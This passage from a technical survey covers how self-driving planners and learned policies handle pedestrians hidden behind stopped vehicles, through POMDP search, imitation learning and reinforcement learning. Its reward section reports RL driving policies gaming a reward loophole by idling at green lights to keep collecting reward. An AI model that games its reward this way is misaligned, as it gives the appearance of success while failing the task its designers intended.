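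DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree) first draws a fixed number of scenarios, K. Each scenario contains a starting state and the outcomes of all later chance events, so within a scenario, a given sequence of actions always leads to the same result. The tree includes every action but only the observations that occur in these scenarios. With three actions, ten possible observations and four decisions in a row, a full tree has 30⁴ = 810,000 end points, while a DESPOT tree with 64 scenarios has at most 3⁴ × 64 = 5,184. DESPOT also computes an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief, and searches mainly the branches where these bounds are far apart. It penalizes large plans because a complicated plan might suit the sampled scenarios only by luck.

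The Adaptive Belief Tree, which Kollarčík and Hanzálek used, stores every simulation as a full sequence of states, actions, observations and rewards. It estimates the value of an action at a given belief by averaging over all stored sequences that include that action there. After the car acts, the planner keeps the part of the tree that matches what happened and adds new samples if too few remain. Their planner chose accelerations along a fixed path and drove without collisions in simulations that used traffic filmed from the air at two intersections.

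| Method | What it samples | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| POMCP | One state per simulation, with new chance outcomes at every step | A bonus for rarely tried actions |
| DESPOT | A fixed set of scenarios, with all chance outcomes drawn in advance | Upper and lower bounds on the value of each belief |
| Adaptive Belief Tree | Whole simulated sequences, which it stores and reuses | The same kind of bonus as POMCP |

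All three can miss rare events, for the same reason that a particle filter can. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian is 1 in 1,000, and the planner draws 64 scenarios. About 94% of the time, none of them will contain a pedestrian, and the car will hold its speed. In the other 6%, at least one will, and the planner will act as if the chance were 1 in 64 or more. A car that drew new scenarios ten times a second would brake in about one cycle in 16 and hold its speed in the rest.

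The remedy is again to simulate the dangerous event more often than it occurs and give it a smaller weight, a method called importance sampling. The planner could put a pedestrian in half of the scenarios, multiply their results by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and multiply the results of the others by 0.999/0.5 ≈ 2. The average stays correct, and almost every search includes a pedestrian.

### QMDP and the value of looking

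QMDP is a much cheaper approximation. It takes account of uncertainty when choosing the next action, but assumes that the car will know the true state from then on. It values an action as

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) [R(s, a) + γ V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of acting as well as possible from the next state s′ with full knowledge of it. If chance affects s′, the formula averages over the possible outcomes. QMDP therefore lets the car choose a different action for each true state, even when no sensor could tell those states apart.

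Suppose the car has stopped beside a van, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the van hides someone about to cross. The car can drive on, wait for a second, or creep forward until it can see past the van. Creeping counts as 1.5 s, including a penalty for jerky driving. If someone is there, letting them cross takes another 5 s. A collision still counts as 100,000 s, and there is no discounting.

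| Action now | True average cost | Cost under QMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 s | 100 s |
| Wait for 1 s | 2.505 s | 1.005 s |
| Creep forward | 1.505 s | 1.505 s |

Creeping is the best choice. Waiting delays the car by a second and reveals nothing, so the car would still have to creep forward afterwards. QMDP assumes that after either action the car will know whether anyone is there, so it chooses the one with the shorter delay, which is waiting. A second later the belief is the same and QMDP waits again, so the car never moves. If creeping had delayed the car by only 0.9 s, QMDP would have chosen it, but only for the shorter delay, because QMDP never gives an action credit for revealing something.

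QMDP does take danger into account. If the belief includes a hidden person and the next action would carry the car past them, the average includes the collision, and the car can slow down. But when actions are short, QMDP tends to brake late, because until the last moment it assumes the car will find out in time whether someone is there.

A better view lets the car pass the row of stopped vehicles with less delay. If moving half a metre away from them lets the car see a person from 8 m instead of 6 m, it can stop in time from 9.3 m/s, and slowing down over 30 m adds 0.56 s instead of 1.1 s. POMCP, DESPOT and the Adaptive Belief Tree can find this saving of about half a second because they plan separately for each observation. They need an observation model that includes how the view changes with the car's position, and enough samples with a pedestrian in them.

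A policy can also learn to move the car for a better view. In *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception*, Jia, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained such a policy by trial and error in simulation. In one scenario, a slow truck blocks the view of the oncoming lane. The policy makes a cautious probing movement to see past it, then either overtakes or drops back. A planner that guarded against everywhere a hidden vehicle could reach stayed behind the truck. The policy's training reward was positive for completing a three-second movement, zero for a risky one and negative for a collision. None of these directly rewards a better view, so the policy must have learned to look because doing so led to better results later.

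### Hi-Drive: planning for city streets in general

Earlier POMDP planners usually handled one type of place, such as an intersection or a multi-lane road. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2024) presented *BoT-Drive*, a planner for general city driving. They later renamed it *Hi-Drive*, and *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted the paper in 2025.

Hi-Drive treats each driver's intended manoeuvre and driving style as hidden, and updates its belief about them with filters. The car's own actions are also whole manoeuvres. It can follow its lane for 2 s or spend 4 s changing lanes to the left or right, while a driver model supplies the steering and acceleration. The planner therefore makes at most five decisions in a row over its 9 s horizon, which gives no more than 3⁵ = 243 action sequences, compared with 3⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10²¹, if it chose among three actions every 0.2 s.

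A DESPOT search picks the manoeuvres, and a second stage then refines the exact trajectory. The second stage draws new scenarios by importance sampling, generates a candidate trajectory in each, and scores every candidate against all the scenarios. The 2024 version of the paper tested what each part contributes, using 100 traffic scenes from Shanghai that lasted 40 s each:

| Version | Collisions | Missed goal | Time to goal |
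|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 0% | 0% | 41.4 s |
| Only the most likely scenario | 2% | 0% | 42.8 s |
| No importance sampling | 1% | 0.1% | 41.4 s |
| 4 s horizon instead of 9 s | 0% | 1.1% | 43.1 s |

Planning for only the most likely future made the car both less safe and slower. Another planner in the study tested candidate manoeuvres against sampled behaviour but never updated its belief during the look-ahead, and it collided in 1.9% of runs. Such a planner makes the opposite mistake to QMDP. It plans as if the car will learn nothing more, so it assigns no value to edging toward the next lane to find out whether another driver will yield.

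These differences are small, and 100 scenes without a collision are too few to show reliably how often rare crashes happen. In a larger test on nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving for closed-loop simulation, Hi-Drive collided in 0.81% of 1,118 regular scenes (about 9) and 4.41% of 272 difficult ones (about 12). Excluding the collisions that Jin and colleagues blame on pedestrians who did not react to the car leaves no regular scenes and about 4 difficult scenes with collisions. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing planners in a simulator whose pedestrians ignore cars, but they are the collisions that matter most here, because a real person who steps out from between vehicles may not react in time either.

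### Vec-QMDP: the same kind of search in milliseconds

Hi-Drive is slow, taking 503 ms to produce a plan in later tests by much of the same team. A car at 25 mph travels 5.6 m in that time, and the person comes into view only 6 m away. Unless a separate emergency brake acted first, the car would hit the person at more than 24 mph.

Vec-QMDP, which Jin and colleagues presented at the conference *Robotics: Science and Systems* in July 2026, reaches its best driving performance with 14 ms of planning, during which the car moves 16 cm. The total time is 65 ms, or about 0.7 m of travel, when it includes running the neural network that predicts other road users.

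Much of the speed comes from the QMDP approximation. In a full search, scenarios that produce the same observations must share the same next action, so the planner has to evaluate them together. QMDP drops this requirement. After the first action, each of Vec-QMDP's 64 scenarios becomes an independent tree, and the planner gives eight of them to each of eight processor threads. Each thread uses SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, to simulate its eight scenarios in step and to check the car against several other road users at the same time. The planner stores the data in contiguous blocks of memory so that these instructions work well.

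Jin and colleagues measured the effect as the number of simulated steps per millisecond. Vec-QMDP managed 1,683, against 11 for a version of Hi-Drive that also ran on eight threads and took 259 ms per plan. They also tested two parts of the design separately:

- **Threads:** Using eight threads instead of one made the search nearly eight times faster.
- **Load balancing:** One rule keeps the eight scenarios in a thread at similar depths, so that fewer of them sit idle. It added up to 24% to the speed but barely changed the driving score.

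The planner ran on an Intel server processor. Based on earlier results on a smaller embedded computer, Jin and colleagues expect planning to be about 2.2 times slower on that hardware, which is still only about 31 ms per plan. When they allowed up to 100 ms for planning, the driving score stopped improving at around 14 ms. More computing time would therefore improve this planner's driving little unless its model, actions or rewards also changed.

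The planner searches more than 10,000 futures by trying different actions in the same 64 scenarios, so its speed does not mean that it considers many more versions of the world. Jin and colleagues say that the planner can detect unlikely but dangerous events, such as aggressive cut-ins. Importance sampling helps with these, but, as in Hi-Drive, only in the second stage, after the search has chosen the manoeuvres. Other road users follow fixed predicted paths during the search, so the planner cannot work out whether a driver would make room for the car.

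Vec-QMDP had slightly better safety scores than the eight-thread version of Hi-Drive, which did a full POMDP search. Its score out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions was 99.4 against 98.7 in regular scenes, and 96.8 against 96.3 in difficult ones. Jin and colleagues take this to suggest that the QMDP approximation does not reduce safety. But the main weakness of QMDP is that it does not count a better view as a benefit, so Vec-QMDP can shift the car a metre to either side but has no reason to do so just to see into a gap. This test would hardly show that weakness, because nuPlan gives the planner the positions and speeds of road users directly, and the car gains little by moving to get a better view.

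Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their planner cannot fully account for deliberate information gathering. As a partial remedy, they added a reward for reducing uncertainty and tested it on RockSample, a standard puzzle in which a robot must find out which rocks are worth collecting. With the extra reward, their planner scored 16.8 against 13.4 for DESPOT and was 157 times faster. This is encouraging, but RockSample centers on gathering information. On the road, a general reward for reducing uncertainty would also encourage the car to learn things that don't affect its decision, and someone would have to choose how much delay the information is worth.

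### What still limits the search

Search planners usually choose among very few actions. Taş and colleagues list earlier driving planners with only three, four or five. They tested up to 33 different accelerations and found that POMCP's usual rule for choosing actions became inefficient, because it treats braking at 1 m/s² and at 1.125 m/s² as unrelated. A rule that assumes similar actions have similar results roughly halved the error after 20,000 simulations in a scenario with an imminent collision. It took at most 10% longer to run. But in a scenario with a low risk of collision, the basic version of this rule did worst, because poor early estimates drew it toward the wrong group of actions. Neural networks can also steer the search toward promising actions, as in *HyPlan* and Huang and colleagues' planner.

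Leaving an action out of the search can change the decision. Suppose the car beside the stopped vehicles can also slow to 20 mph, and would then hit the person at about 10 mph instead of 19. Suppose too that the collision penalty grows with the cube of the impact speed, much as Hi-Drive's grows with the cube of driving speed. On the ordinary street, slowing to 20 mph then has an average cost of 0.83 s, lower than either of the original options, which were holding 25 mph (1.0 s) and slowing to 17.6 mph (1.1 s).

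The planner's decision also depends on how hard it can brake. Taş and colleagues limited braking to a comfortable 3 m/s². With that limit, a planner would calculate that it must slow to 5.4 m/s to be able to stop within 6 m, which would delay the car by 2.8 s instead of 1.1 s. It would therefore slow down at fewer gaps, but by more each time.

A short horizon is usually less of a problem for avoiding hidden pedestrians than for reaching the correct lane in time. At 25 mph, Vec-QMDP's 8 s horizon covers about 90 m of road. The 4 s version of Hi-Drive failed to reach the correct lane in time. A longer horizon requires either more successive decisions or longer manoeuvres, and it relies on predictions that become less certain the further ahead they look.

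Engineers also set the rewards by hand, and the resulting trade-offs can be surprising. Taş and colleagues gave a collision a penalty of 10,000, regardless of speed. Driving below the target speed incurred a penalty of 100 × log(1 + Δv²) per one-second step, where Δv is the shortfall in m/s. Slowing from 11.2 to 7.9 m/s therefore adds a penalty of about 250 per second, or about 940 over the 3.8 s it takes to cover 30 m. With these weights, the car would slow down only if the chance of hitting someone exceeded about 9%. Taş and colleagues chose the weights to compare search methods, not to drive past hidden pedestrians, but a search that used them on a real street would hold its speed even outside a school at drop-off time. Anyone evaluating a planner can do this calculation without running the planner, if its developers disclose the rewards.

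## Learning to drive from recorded driving

Imitation learning needs no hand-written reward. Engineers record people driving and train a network to reproduce what they did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the recordings become a long list of pairs. Each pair holds an observation oᵢ, which is what the sensors delivered at one moment and perhaps just before it, and the driver's action aᵢ. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise

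Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the driver's, for example as the squared difference in speed.

This sum has no term for collisions or for reaching the destination. *Sequence of Expert* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the actual goal, a high total reward when the policy itself is driving.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a policy has a slight bias that moves the car 10 cm off the lane centre every second. The recorded drivers stayed near the centre, so the policy has hardly any examples of driving off-centre and steers worse there. Suppose this extra error adds half of the current offset every second. Each second, the offset x becomes 1.5x + 0.1, so a car that starts at the centre is off by 0.10, 0.25, 0.48 and 0.81 m after one, two, three and four seconds. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it crosses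 the lane marking after four seconds.

An open-loop test would miss this drift because it puts the car back on the recorded path before each prediction, so it measures only the first 10 cm. Halving the bias would delay the crossing by less than two seconds. But if the policy corrected half of its offset every second, the offset x, in metres, would become 0.5x + 0.1 each second and settle at 20 cm, even with the original bias. Teaching the policy to recover therefore helps more than making it slightly more accurate.

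Li and colleagues saw the effect in planners they trained on the nuPlan recordings. Open-loop accuracy improved steadily during training while closed-loop scores fluctuated, and the best closed-loop score often came before the end of training. Training runs that differed only in their random seeds had almost the same open-loop error but drove quite differently. The researchers used these differences by having two such networks take turns planning, so that one could correct a drift the other would have let grow. This improved nearly every planner they tried.

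### Teaching the policy to recover

The simplest remedy is to add examples in which the car has already drifted. In *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues do this in the driving simulator CARLA by adding a second set of virtual cameras, shifted sideways and rotated at random. The path to copy stays where it was, so it leads from the shifted position back to the lane centre. The largest shift is half the difference between the lane's width and the car's, or 0.8 m in the example above. The maximum rotation falls from 15° with no shift to zero at the largest shift. Such examples teach the car to return to the lane centre, but not what to do if it approaches a queue of traffic too fast.

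Closed-loop fine-tuning finds the unfamiliar situations by letting the policy drive. In DAgger, the classic method, an expert gives the right action for each situation the policy got into, and engineers retrain the policy with those answers added to the training data. Expert answers on that scale are expensive. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer methods such as CAT-K and RoaD use the recorded human trajectory to guide the policy's driving, then train on the result.

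Gong and colleagues' own method needs no expert during driving:

1. Let the policy drive in simulation, and collect the situations that led to failures, risks or conflicts.
2. Keep those in which a good action was still available. Score a fixed set of candidate trajectories in each, and make a feasible one the new target.
3. Train on the new targets together with earlier corrections, so that the policy does not forget them.

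After a few rounds, a planner that started with a moderate score matched or beat the best published planners on nuPlan. But as in any closed-loop test, passing the stopped vehicles too fast counts as a mistake only if someone steps out in the simulation.

### Picking one path instead of an average

Drivers in the same situation do different things, and a policy trained on squared error learns the average. At a fork where half the drivers went left and half went right, the average path runs between the two roads. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) avoids this by using a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic trajectory, step by step. Different noise can lead to different trajectories, so the model can represent both branches while each trajectory follows only one.

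The same applies to speed. If nine drivers in ten pass the stopped vehicles at 25 mph and one slows to 17.6 mph, the average is 24.3 mph, which none of them chose. An accurate diffusion model would produce 25 mph nine times in ten and 17.6 mph otherwise, which matches the drivers better but still does not account for the danger. Averaging can also help by accident. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found that nearly all the leading CARLA models of the time relied on averaging to slow down when several futures were possible.

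### Copying the driver's last action

A single image leaves out a lot, including how fast other cars are moving. Giving the policy earlier observations can supply some of this information, but they also reveal what the driver was just doing, and two older papers showed why this can make the policy worse.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking almost perfectly from that light, so it may learn to brake only when the light is on, and never for pedestrians. This is causal confusion, in which the network relies on something that accompanies the driver's action but does not cause it. Covering the dashboard makes the network drive better, even though it removes information.

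De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* as evidence that this happens in realistic driving. A policy that also received the car's past positions predicted unseen recordings better than one that did not, but when it drove, it collided 6.5 times on average instead of 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. To address this, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by asking an expert or letting the network act.

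*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the most common case, in which the policy copies the driver's previous action. Its example is a car waiting at a red light. Suppose the recording has ten decisions per second and covers 30 s of waiting and 10 s of driving. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong once in about 400 decisions, when the light turns green, but on the road it would repeat its own last action and never move off.

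Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots by measuring how well each policy's next action could be predicted from its previous nine. In all six cases the trained policy was more predictable than the expert it had copied, and for a humanoid the prediction error was 38 times smaller. More predictable policies tended to perform worse. As a remedy, they trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make that recovery fail. The policy could still keep whatever information about the previous action it needed to choose the next one.

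Causal confusion remains a problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that, apart from the expensive option of asking an expert during driving, each form has needed its own fix, and none of these fixes has been shown to work on another form. In the design it analyses, copying the input is the exact solution to the training problem, so more data would not help. One recent fix, *GABRIL* (2025), uses recordings of where people looked to direct the network toward the parts of the image that mattered.

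KE:SAI keeps the policy from relying too heavily on the car's speed and route by withholding both at first. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the car's present speed predicts its future speed well, but a policy that relies on this brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The network therefore first learns to interpret camera images without receiving the car's speed. In the second stage, it receives the speed and learns to drive. It receives points along the intended route only in the third stage, and even then three quarters of the training examples omit them. The policy sees only the current front image and one from a second earlier. This limits copying, but it also limits memory, so the policy would have no record of a person who walked in between the stopped vehicles two seconds ago.

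### When the expert knows more than the student

Human driving is costly to collect in a simulator. Researchers often write a program to drive instead, and give it the exact position of every road user. A student network with ordinary sensors then learns to copy this expert. In CARLA, such students had stopped improving well below the level of their experts. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, published in December 2025, traced part of the gap to three mismatches:

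- **Visibility:** The expert reacted to road users that the student could not see. Nguyen and colleagues removed these from the expert's input, and also made it ignore traffic lights outside the camera's view. The new expert slows down at junctions with a blocked view and beside dense rows of parked vehicles.
- **Uncertainty:** The expert knew everyone's exact speed and acceleration, so it could leave margins too small for the student to judge. The new expert stops once enough of a moving pedestrian is visible, instead of waiting for a predicted collision. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across traffic, it treats other vehicles as twice as long, wide and high as they are.
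- **Intent:** The expert had a detailed route, while the student had one target point somewhere ahead. The student tended to steer straight for that point, even when an obstacle was in the way. The old network added the point at the last stage of planning. The new one processes it together with the scene, and receives the previous, current and next points.

They measured the effect with CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed times a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every fault. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the factor by 0.5 and hitting a vehicle by 0.6, so a car that finishes its route after hitting two vehicles scores 36. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

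| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert and student | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Visibility and uncertainty mismatches reduced | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point processed together with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Radar added | 42.6 | 90.0 |
| Larger and more varied dataset, smaller image network | 50.0 | 94.0 |
| Steering controller retuned | 57.7 | 94.7 |
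| Larger image network restored | 62.9 | 95.3 |
| The new expert itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The first change is the most informative. The student gained 11.5 points on the long routes, even though its network and the amount of data stayed the same and the new expert drove no better than the old one. Nguyen and colleagues found that the student's collisions with vehicles fell from 1.37 to 0.65 per km. They corrected visibility and uncertainty together, so the scores do not show how much each correction contributed. Scores on the short routes changed much less, since a car has little time to make mistakes in 150 m.

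Some of the later gains are less certain. On the long routes, the gain from using three target points instead of one was smaller than the variation between training runs, although it was clearer on the short routes. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the controller on a route in one of the six towns that Longest6 v2 uses, so part of the resulting gain may not carry over to other places. Correcting the intent mismatch also made the car leave its route more often, 0.33 times per km instead of 0.10, because steering toward the target point had been helping it recover from drift.

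The final student still generalised poorly. On long routes through another simulated town, it scored 4.0 on a related measure when its training data did not include that town and 14.7 when they did. The original expert scored 58.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of this gap to problems with behaviour cloning itself, such as the way small errors build up.

### The wrong lesson about hidden people

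Suppose the original expert passes the row of stopped vehicles 1,000 times, and a person steps out once. The expert knows in advance which pass that will be, so it brakes before the person comes into view and holds 25 mph on the other 999 passes. Until the person appears, the student's camera images don't show whether anyone will step out. At best, the student can learn to brake at random, once in 1,000 passes. It may also learn to brake in response to a coincidence, such as the colour of the van on the pass when the expert braked.

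The recordings also lack the examples the student needs most. The expert always slowed before the person appeared, so no recording shows someone stepping out 6 m ahead of a car doing 25 mph. An expert that can see through vans also never has to slow down in case someone is behind one, and, like a QMDP planner, it has no reason to move over for a better view.

Hiding the person from the expert solves only part of this, because an expert that ignored hidden people and kept its speed would hit them. The expert also needs the rule about slowing beside parked vehicles. Nguyen and colleagues' visibility rules lower the target speed by at most 1.75 m/s in total, mostly on streets with a limit of 30 km/h (8.3 m/s). With the 6 m view, 0.2 s reaction time and 7 m/s² braking of the worked example, a car doing 8.3 m/s would hit the person at about 3 m/s. Slowed to 6.6 m/s, it would stop with 1.6 m to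 spare. With the same reduction from 25 mph, the car would still hit the person at about 12.6 mph. The student can therefore learn caution from such an expert, but only as much as the programmers built into the expert.

### Habits that nobody wrote down

A policy trained on recorded driving can learn caution that no engineer programmed. Many people slow down outside a school at drop-off time without working out any probabilities. If the recordings include this behavior and the camera images show the children with their bags, the policy can learn to connect the two. In a model-based planner, an engineer would have to program that connection.

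A policy can learn from recorded driving to slow down for hazards it cannot see only if its input contains the cue and the recorded drivers slowed down in response. A local driver may slow down because they know when the school day ends, which isn't visible on camera. If the drivers always pass parked vehicles at 25 mph, the policy learns to do the same, and any resulting harm will rarely appear in the recordings.

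A clear habit can have little influence on training if it is rare in the data. Suppose one recorded moment in 1,000 shows school drop-off, and a policy drives 3.3 m/s too fast in all of them. This adds 3.3²/1,000 ≈ 0.011 to its average squared error, about as much as a 0.1 m/s error at every moment. Engineers can compensate by changing the mix of examples. In CARLA's usual training data, the car mostly stops at red lights behind other vehicles, so a network can learn to follow the vehicle ahead and ignore the light. Nguyen and colleagues added scenes with longer red lights and no vehicle in front.

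### Models that also give reasons

A vision-language-action model starts from a network that can already interpret images and text, and learns to produce driving trajectories. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, the latest model in the company's Alpamayo series, in November. It has 2 billion parameters and takes in video from around the car, the car's recent motion and navigation instructions. When needed, the model writes out what is happening and what the car should do, which NVIDIA calls Chain-of-Causation reasoning. A diffusion model then produces the trajectory.

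Written reasons could help with causal confusion. A recording shows the car slowing down but not the reason, which a note in the training example can supply, such as "slowing because children are getting off the bus". NVIDIA also trained a separate model, AlpaJudge, to score the reasoning in line with human judgements, and used its scores to select training data and as a reward.

A driving model's trajectory may not depend on its written reasoning, even when that reasoning is good. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites findings that similar models for robots barely react when someone changes the wording of their instructions. A tester could check a driving model by altering its written reasoning and seeing whether the trajectory changes. The tester should also check when the model reasons, because it skips reasoning in routine driving, and a clear lane beside a row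 of stopped vehicles may look routine.

The model takes 160 to 190 ms to turn a camera image into a trajectory on NVIDIA's in-car computer, and a car at 25 mph travels about 2 m in that time. This delay takes up nearly all of the 0.2 s reaction time in the worked example, before the brakes have begun to respond.

It is not yet clear how much the reasoning improves the driving. KE:SAI's policy has 68 million parameters and produces no text, yet it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the simulator AlpaSim. However, both are older versions of Alpamayo, and KE:SAI's training data included some scenes made for that simulator. For Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning in simulation improved closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version trained without it, so imitation and reasoning together had left much room for improvement.

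## Learning to drive by trial and error in simulation

Reinforcement learning can train a driving policy without recordings of human drivers. The policy drives in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The policy can learn from the collisions that sometimes happen when it passes stopped vehicles at 25 mph, which recordings of careful drivers almost never show. But this requires a simulator in which the vehicles hide people who sometimes step out, and a reward function that penalizes hitting them heavily enough.

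### One round of training

Most of the policies in this section come from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy in many copies of the simulator, drawing each action at random from the probabilities the policy gives. The resulting record of observations, actions and rewards is a rollout.
2. For each action, add up the rewards that followed, with later ones discounted. Subtract the total that a second network, the critic, predicted from the same observation. The difference is the advantage A, which is positive if things went better than predicted.
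3. Adjust the policy to increase the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ)A). Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip(ρ) keeps that ratio between, for example, 0.8 and 1.2. An action that had a probability of 10% and turned out well gains nothing from rising above 12% in one round, so a few lucky rollouts cannot change the policy much.
4. Discard the rollouts and drive again with the new policy.

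Rare dangers make learning by trial and error slow. At school drop-off, 1 pass in 1,000 ends with someone stepping out. If each update uses 200 passes of the gap at 25 mph, about 82% of updates will include no collision, and holding speed will look 1.1 s better than slowing down. The other 18% will include at least one collision, with a penalty of 100,000 s. The average over many updates favours slowing down, even though most individual updates move the driving policy towards holding speed.

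Engineers can also start from imitation and add a reward. Waymo researchers did this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), using more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving and simple rewards. They grouped the test scenarios by collision risk. Imitation alone could do well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly, but adding the reward cut failures by over 38% in the hardest ones.

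### Self-play among many kinds of driver

In self-play, every road user in the simulation runs the policy that is being trained. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way at Apple, without human driving data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users on a map and gives each a destination. Road users earn rewards for reaching their destinations and penalties for colliding, leaving the road, running red lights and driving uncomfortably.

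The simulator draws different reward weights for each road user, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each receives its own weights as input but cannot observe the others' weights or destinations. To stop the policy from relying on others to drive well, the simulator also has up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments.

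Training covered 1.6 billion km. Most of that driving was uneventful, so the researchers discarded the roughly 80% of steps where the advantage was close to zero. The policy scored 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan with reactive traffic. The comparison in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) gives 92.1 for the rule-based planner PDM-Closed and 85.4 for the best planner that learned from recordings without hand-written refinements.

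In a separate simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two figures are hardly comparable, because the researchers set every simulated road user to prioritise safety and reduced the random disturbances.

### How a policy can act as if it held a belief

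A policy trained among hidden driver types can respond to uncertainty correctly without ever computing a probability. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters at a junction, 900 of the other drivers will give way and 100 will not. Twenty metres before the junction, 180 of those who will give way are still at full speed, and so are 90 of those who will not. These 270 encounters look the same to the policy, so it must treat them all alike. Training then favours the action a with the highest average return,

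Σ_z P(z | o) G(z, a),

where z is the driver type, o is the observation and G(z, a) is the return from action a against that type. In this case P(z | o) is one third for drivers who will not give way, because they account for 90 of the 270 encounters. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds start at 1 to 9, and full speed is 4.5 times likelier from a driver who will not give way, so the odds become 1 to 2.

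The GIGAFLOW policy has no memory, so it can do this only with what it currently observes. If a driver was weaving ten seconds ago but is now driving steadily, the policy treats them like any other steady driver. A recurrent network, by contrast, updates a set of internal numbers with each observation, and training can shape those numbers into an implicit belief.

Suppose that before 1 pass in 1,000, the car glimpses someone walking in between the stopped vehicles, and that 1 in 20 of these people then steps out. On all other passes, the chance of someone stepping out is 1 in 100,000. A policy without memory faces an average chance of about 6 in 100,000 at every gap, which is above the threshold of 1.1 in 100,000, so it should always slow down. A policy with memory can keep its speed unless it has glimpsed someone. But this saves only about 0.1 s per pass on average, after accounting for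 the remaining collision risk, so a network may never learn to remember the glimpse even if it has the capacity to.

The implicit belief also depends on how often events occur in the simulator. If engineers put a person in half of all gaps to speed up learning, the policy will act as if half of all real gaps hid a person, unless the engineers correct for this with importance sampling.

### When the simulator hides nobody

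GIGAFLOW does not explicitly model occlusion. Each road user observes up to 20 of its nearest neighbours within 200 m, even if something blocks the view. Distant traffic is left out, but a car can still observe a person just behind a van. The policy can therefore hold its speed past a row of stopped vehicles and brake when the hidden person starts to move, which no real car could do. The simulated pedestrians run the same policy and usually lose reward in a collision, so they also have a reason to wait.

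Cusumano-Towner and colleagues analyzed the policy's failures in CARLA and found that 20% of its infractions came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car. They class these cases as limitations of the benchmark and say that avoiding such infractions would require drastic overfitting to this type of scenario. But these cases are among the most relevant in the test for a car that must pass people it cannot see.

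*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) measured what a policy learns when the simulator hides some road users. The simulator draws simple camera views, with road users as coloured boxes that parked cars and walls can hide. One policy, Alberti, was trained on images from four cameras. A second policy received a list of road users that included the hidden ones. Both trained by self-play for 50 billion steps.

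The researchers then had each policy take over the same car as it approached a blind corner that hid an oncoming vehicle. Over hundreds of these paired runs, Alberti approached more slowly and was further from the other vehicle when it came into view. After that, the two policies slowed at similar rates. At similar corners with no hidden vehicle, Alberti was just as cautious, but the other policy sped up because its speed depended on information that a real car would not have.

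Alberti had no rule for blind corners, but it learned this caution because cars that approached them too fast sometimes crashed. In medium traffic on the training maps, however, its at-fault collision rate was 0.060, compared with 0.037 for a policy that received the list without other road users' speeds. It also ran more red lights, possibly because a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels. On road layouts from real recordings, Alberti had the lowest collision rate of the three policies, but its input was still coloured boxes rather than real images.

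### What the reward leaves out

Many driving rewards add up separate terms for speed, position and direction, which can create loopholes. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Roach, a popular reward for CARLA that rewards the car for driving at the "right" speed. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car keeps receiving reward. Some policies learned to remain stationary when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but even the final policy approached green lights unusually slowly.

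The researchers replaced this reward with

r = RC × Πp − T,

where RC is the percentage of the route completed in that time step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for lesser faults, such as speeding. A collision ends the episode, so the car loses all the progress it could still have made, and T is a further penalty of 1. Only 100 points are available on a route, so waiting earns nothing.

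The new reward gives less guidance at each step, and it helped only when each update used more simulated driving. The table shows CARLA driving scores on long routes, averaged over five training runs:

| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger updates, the policy trained with the Roach reward got stuck barely driving. The policy trained with the route-completion reward kept improving, and its score rose from 31 to 64 when training grew from 10 million to 300 million samples and the updates were made larger again. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it was told in advance which scenario was coming. The learned policy had perfect perception, so this experiment does not test whether the reward makes a policy cautious about hidden people.

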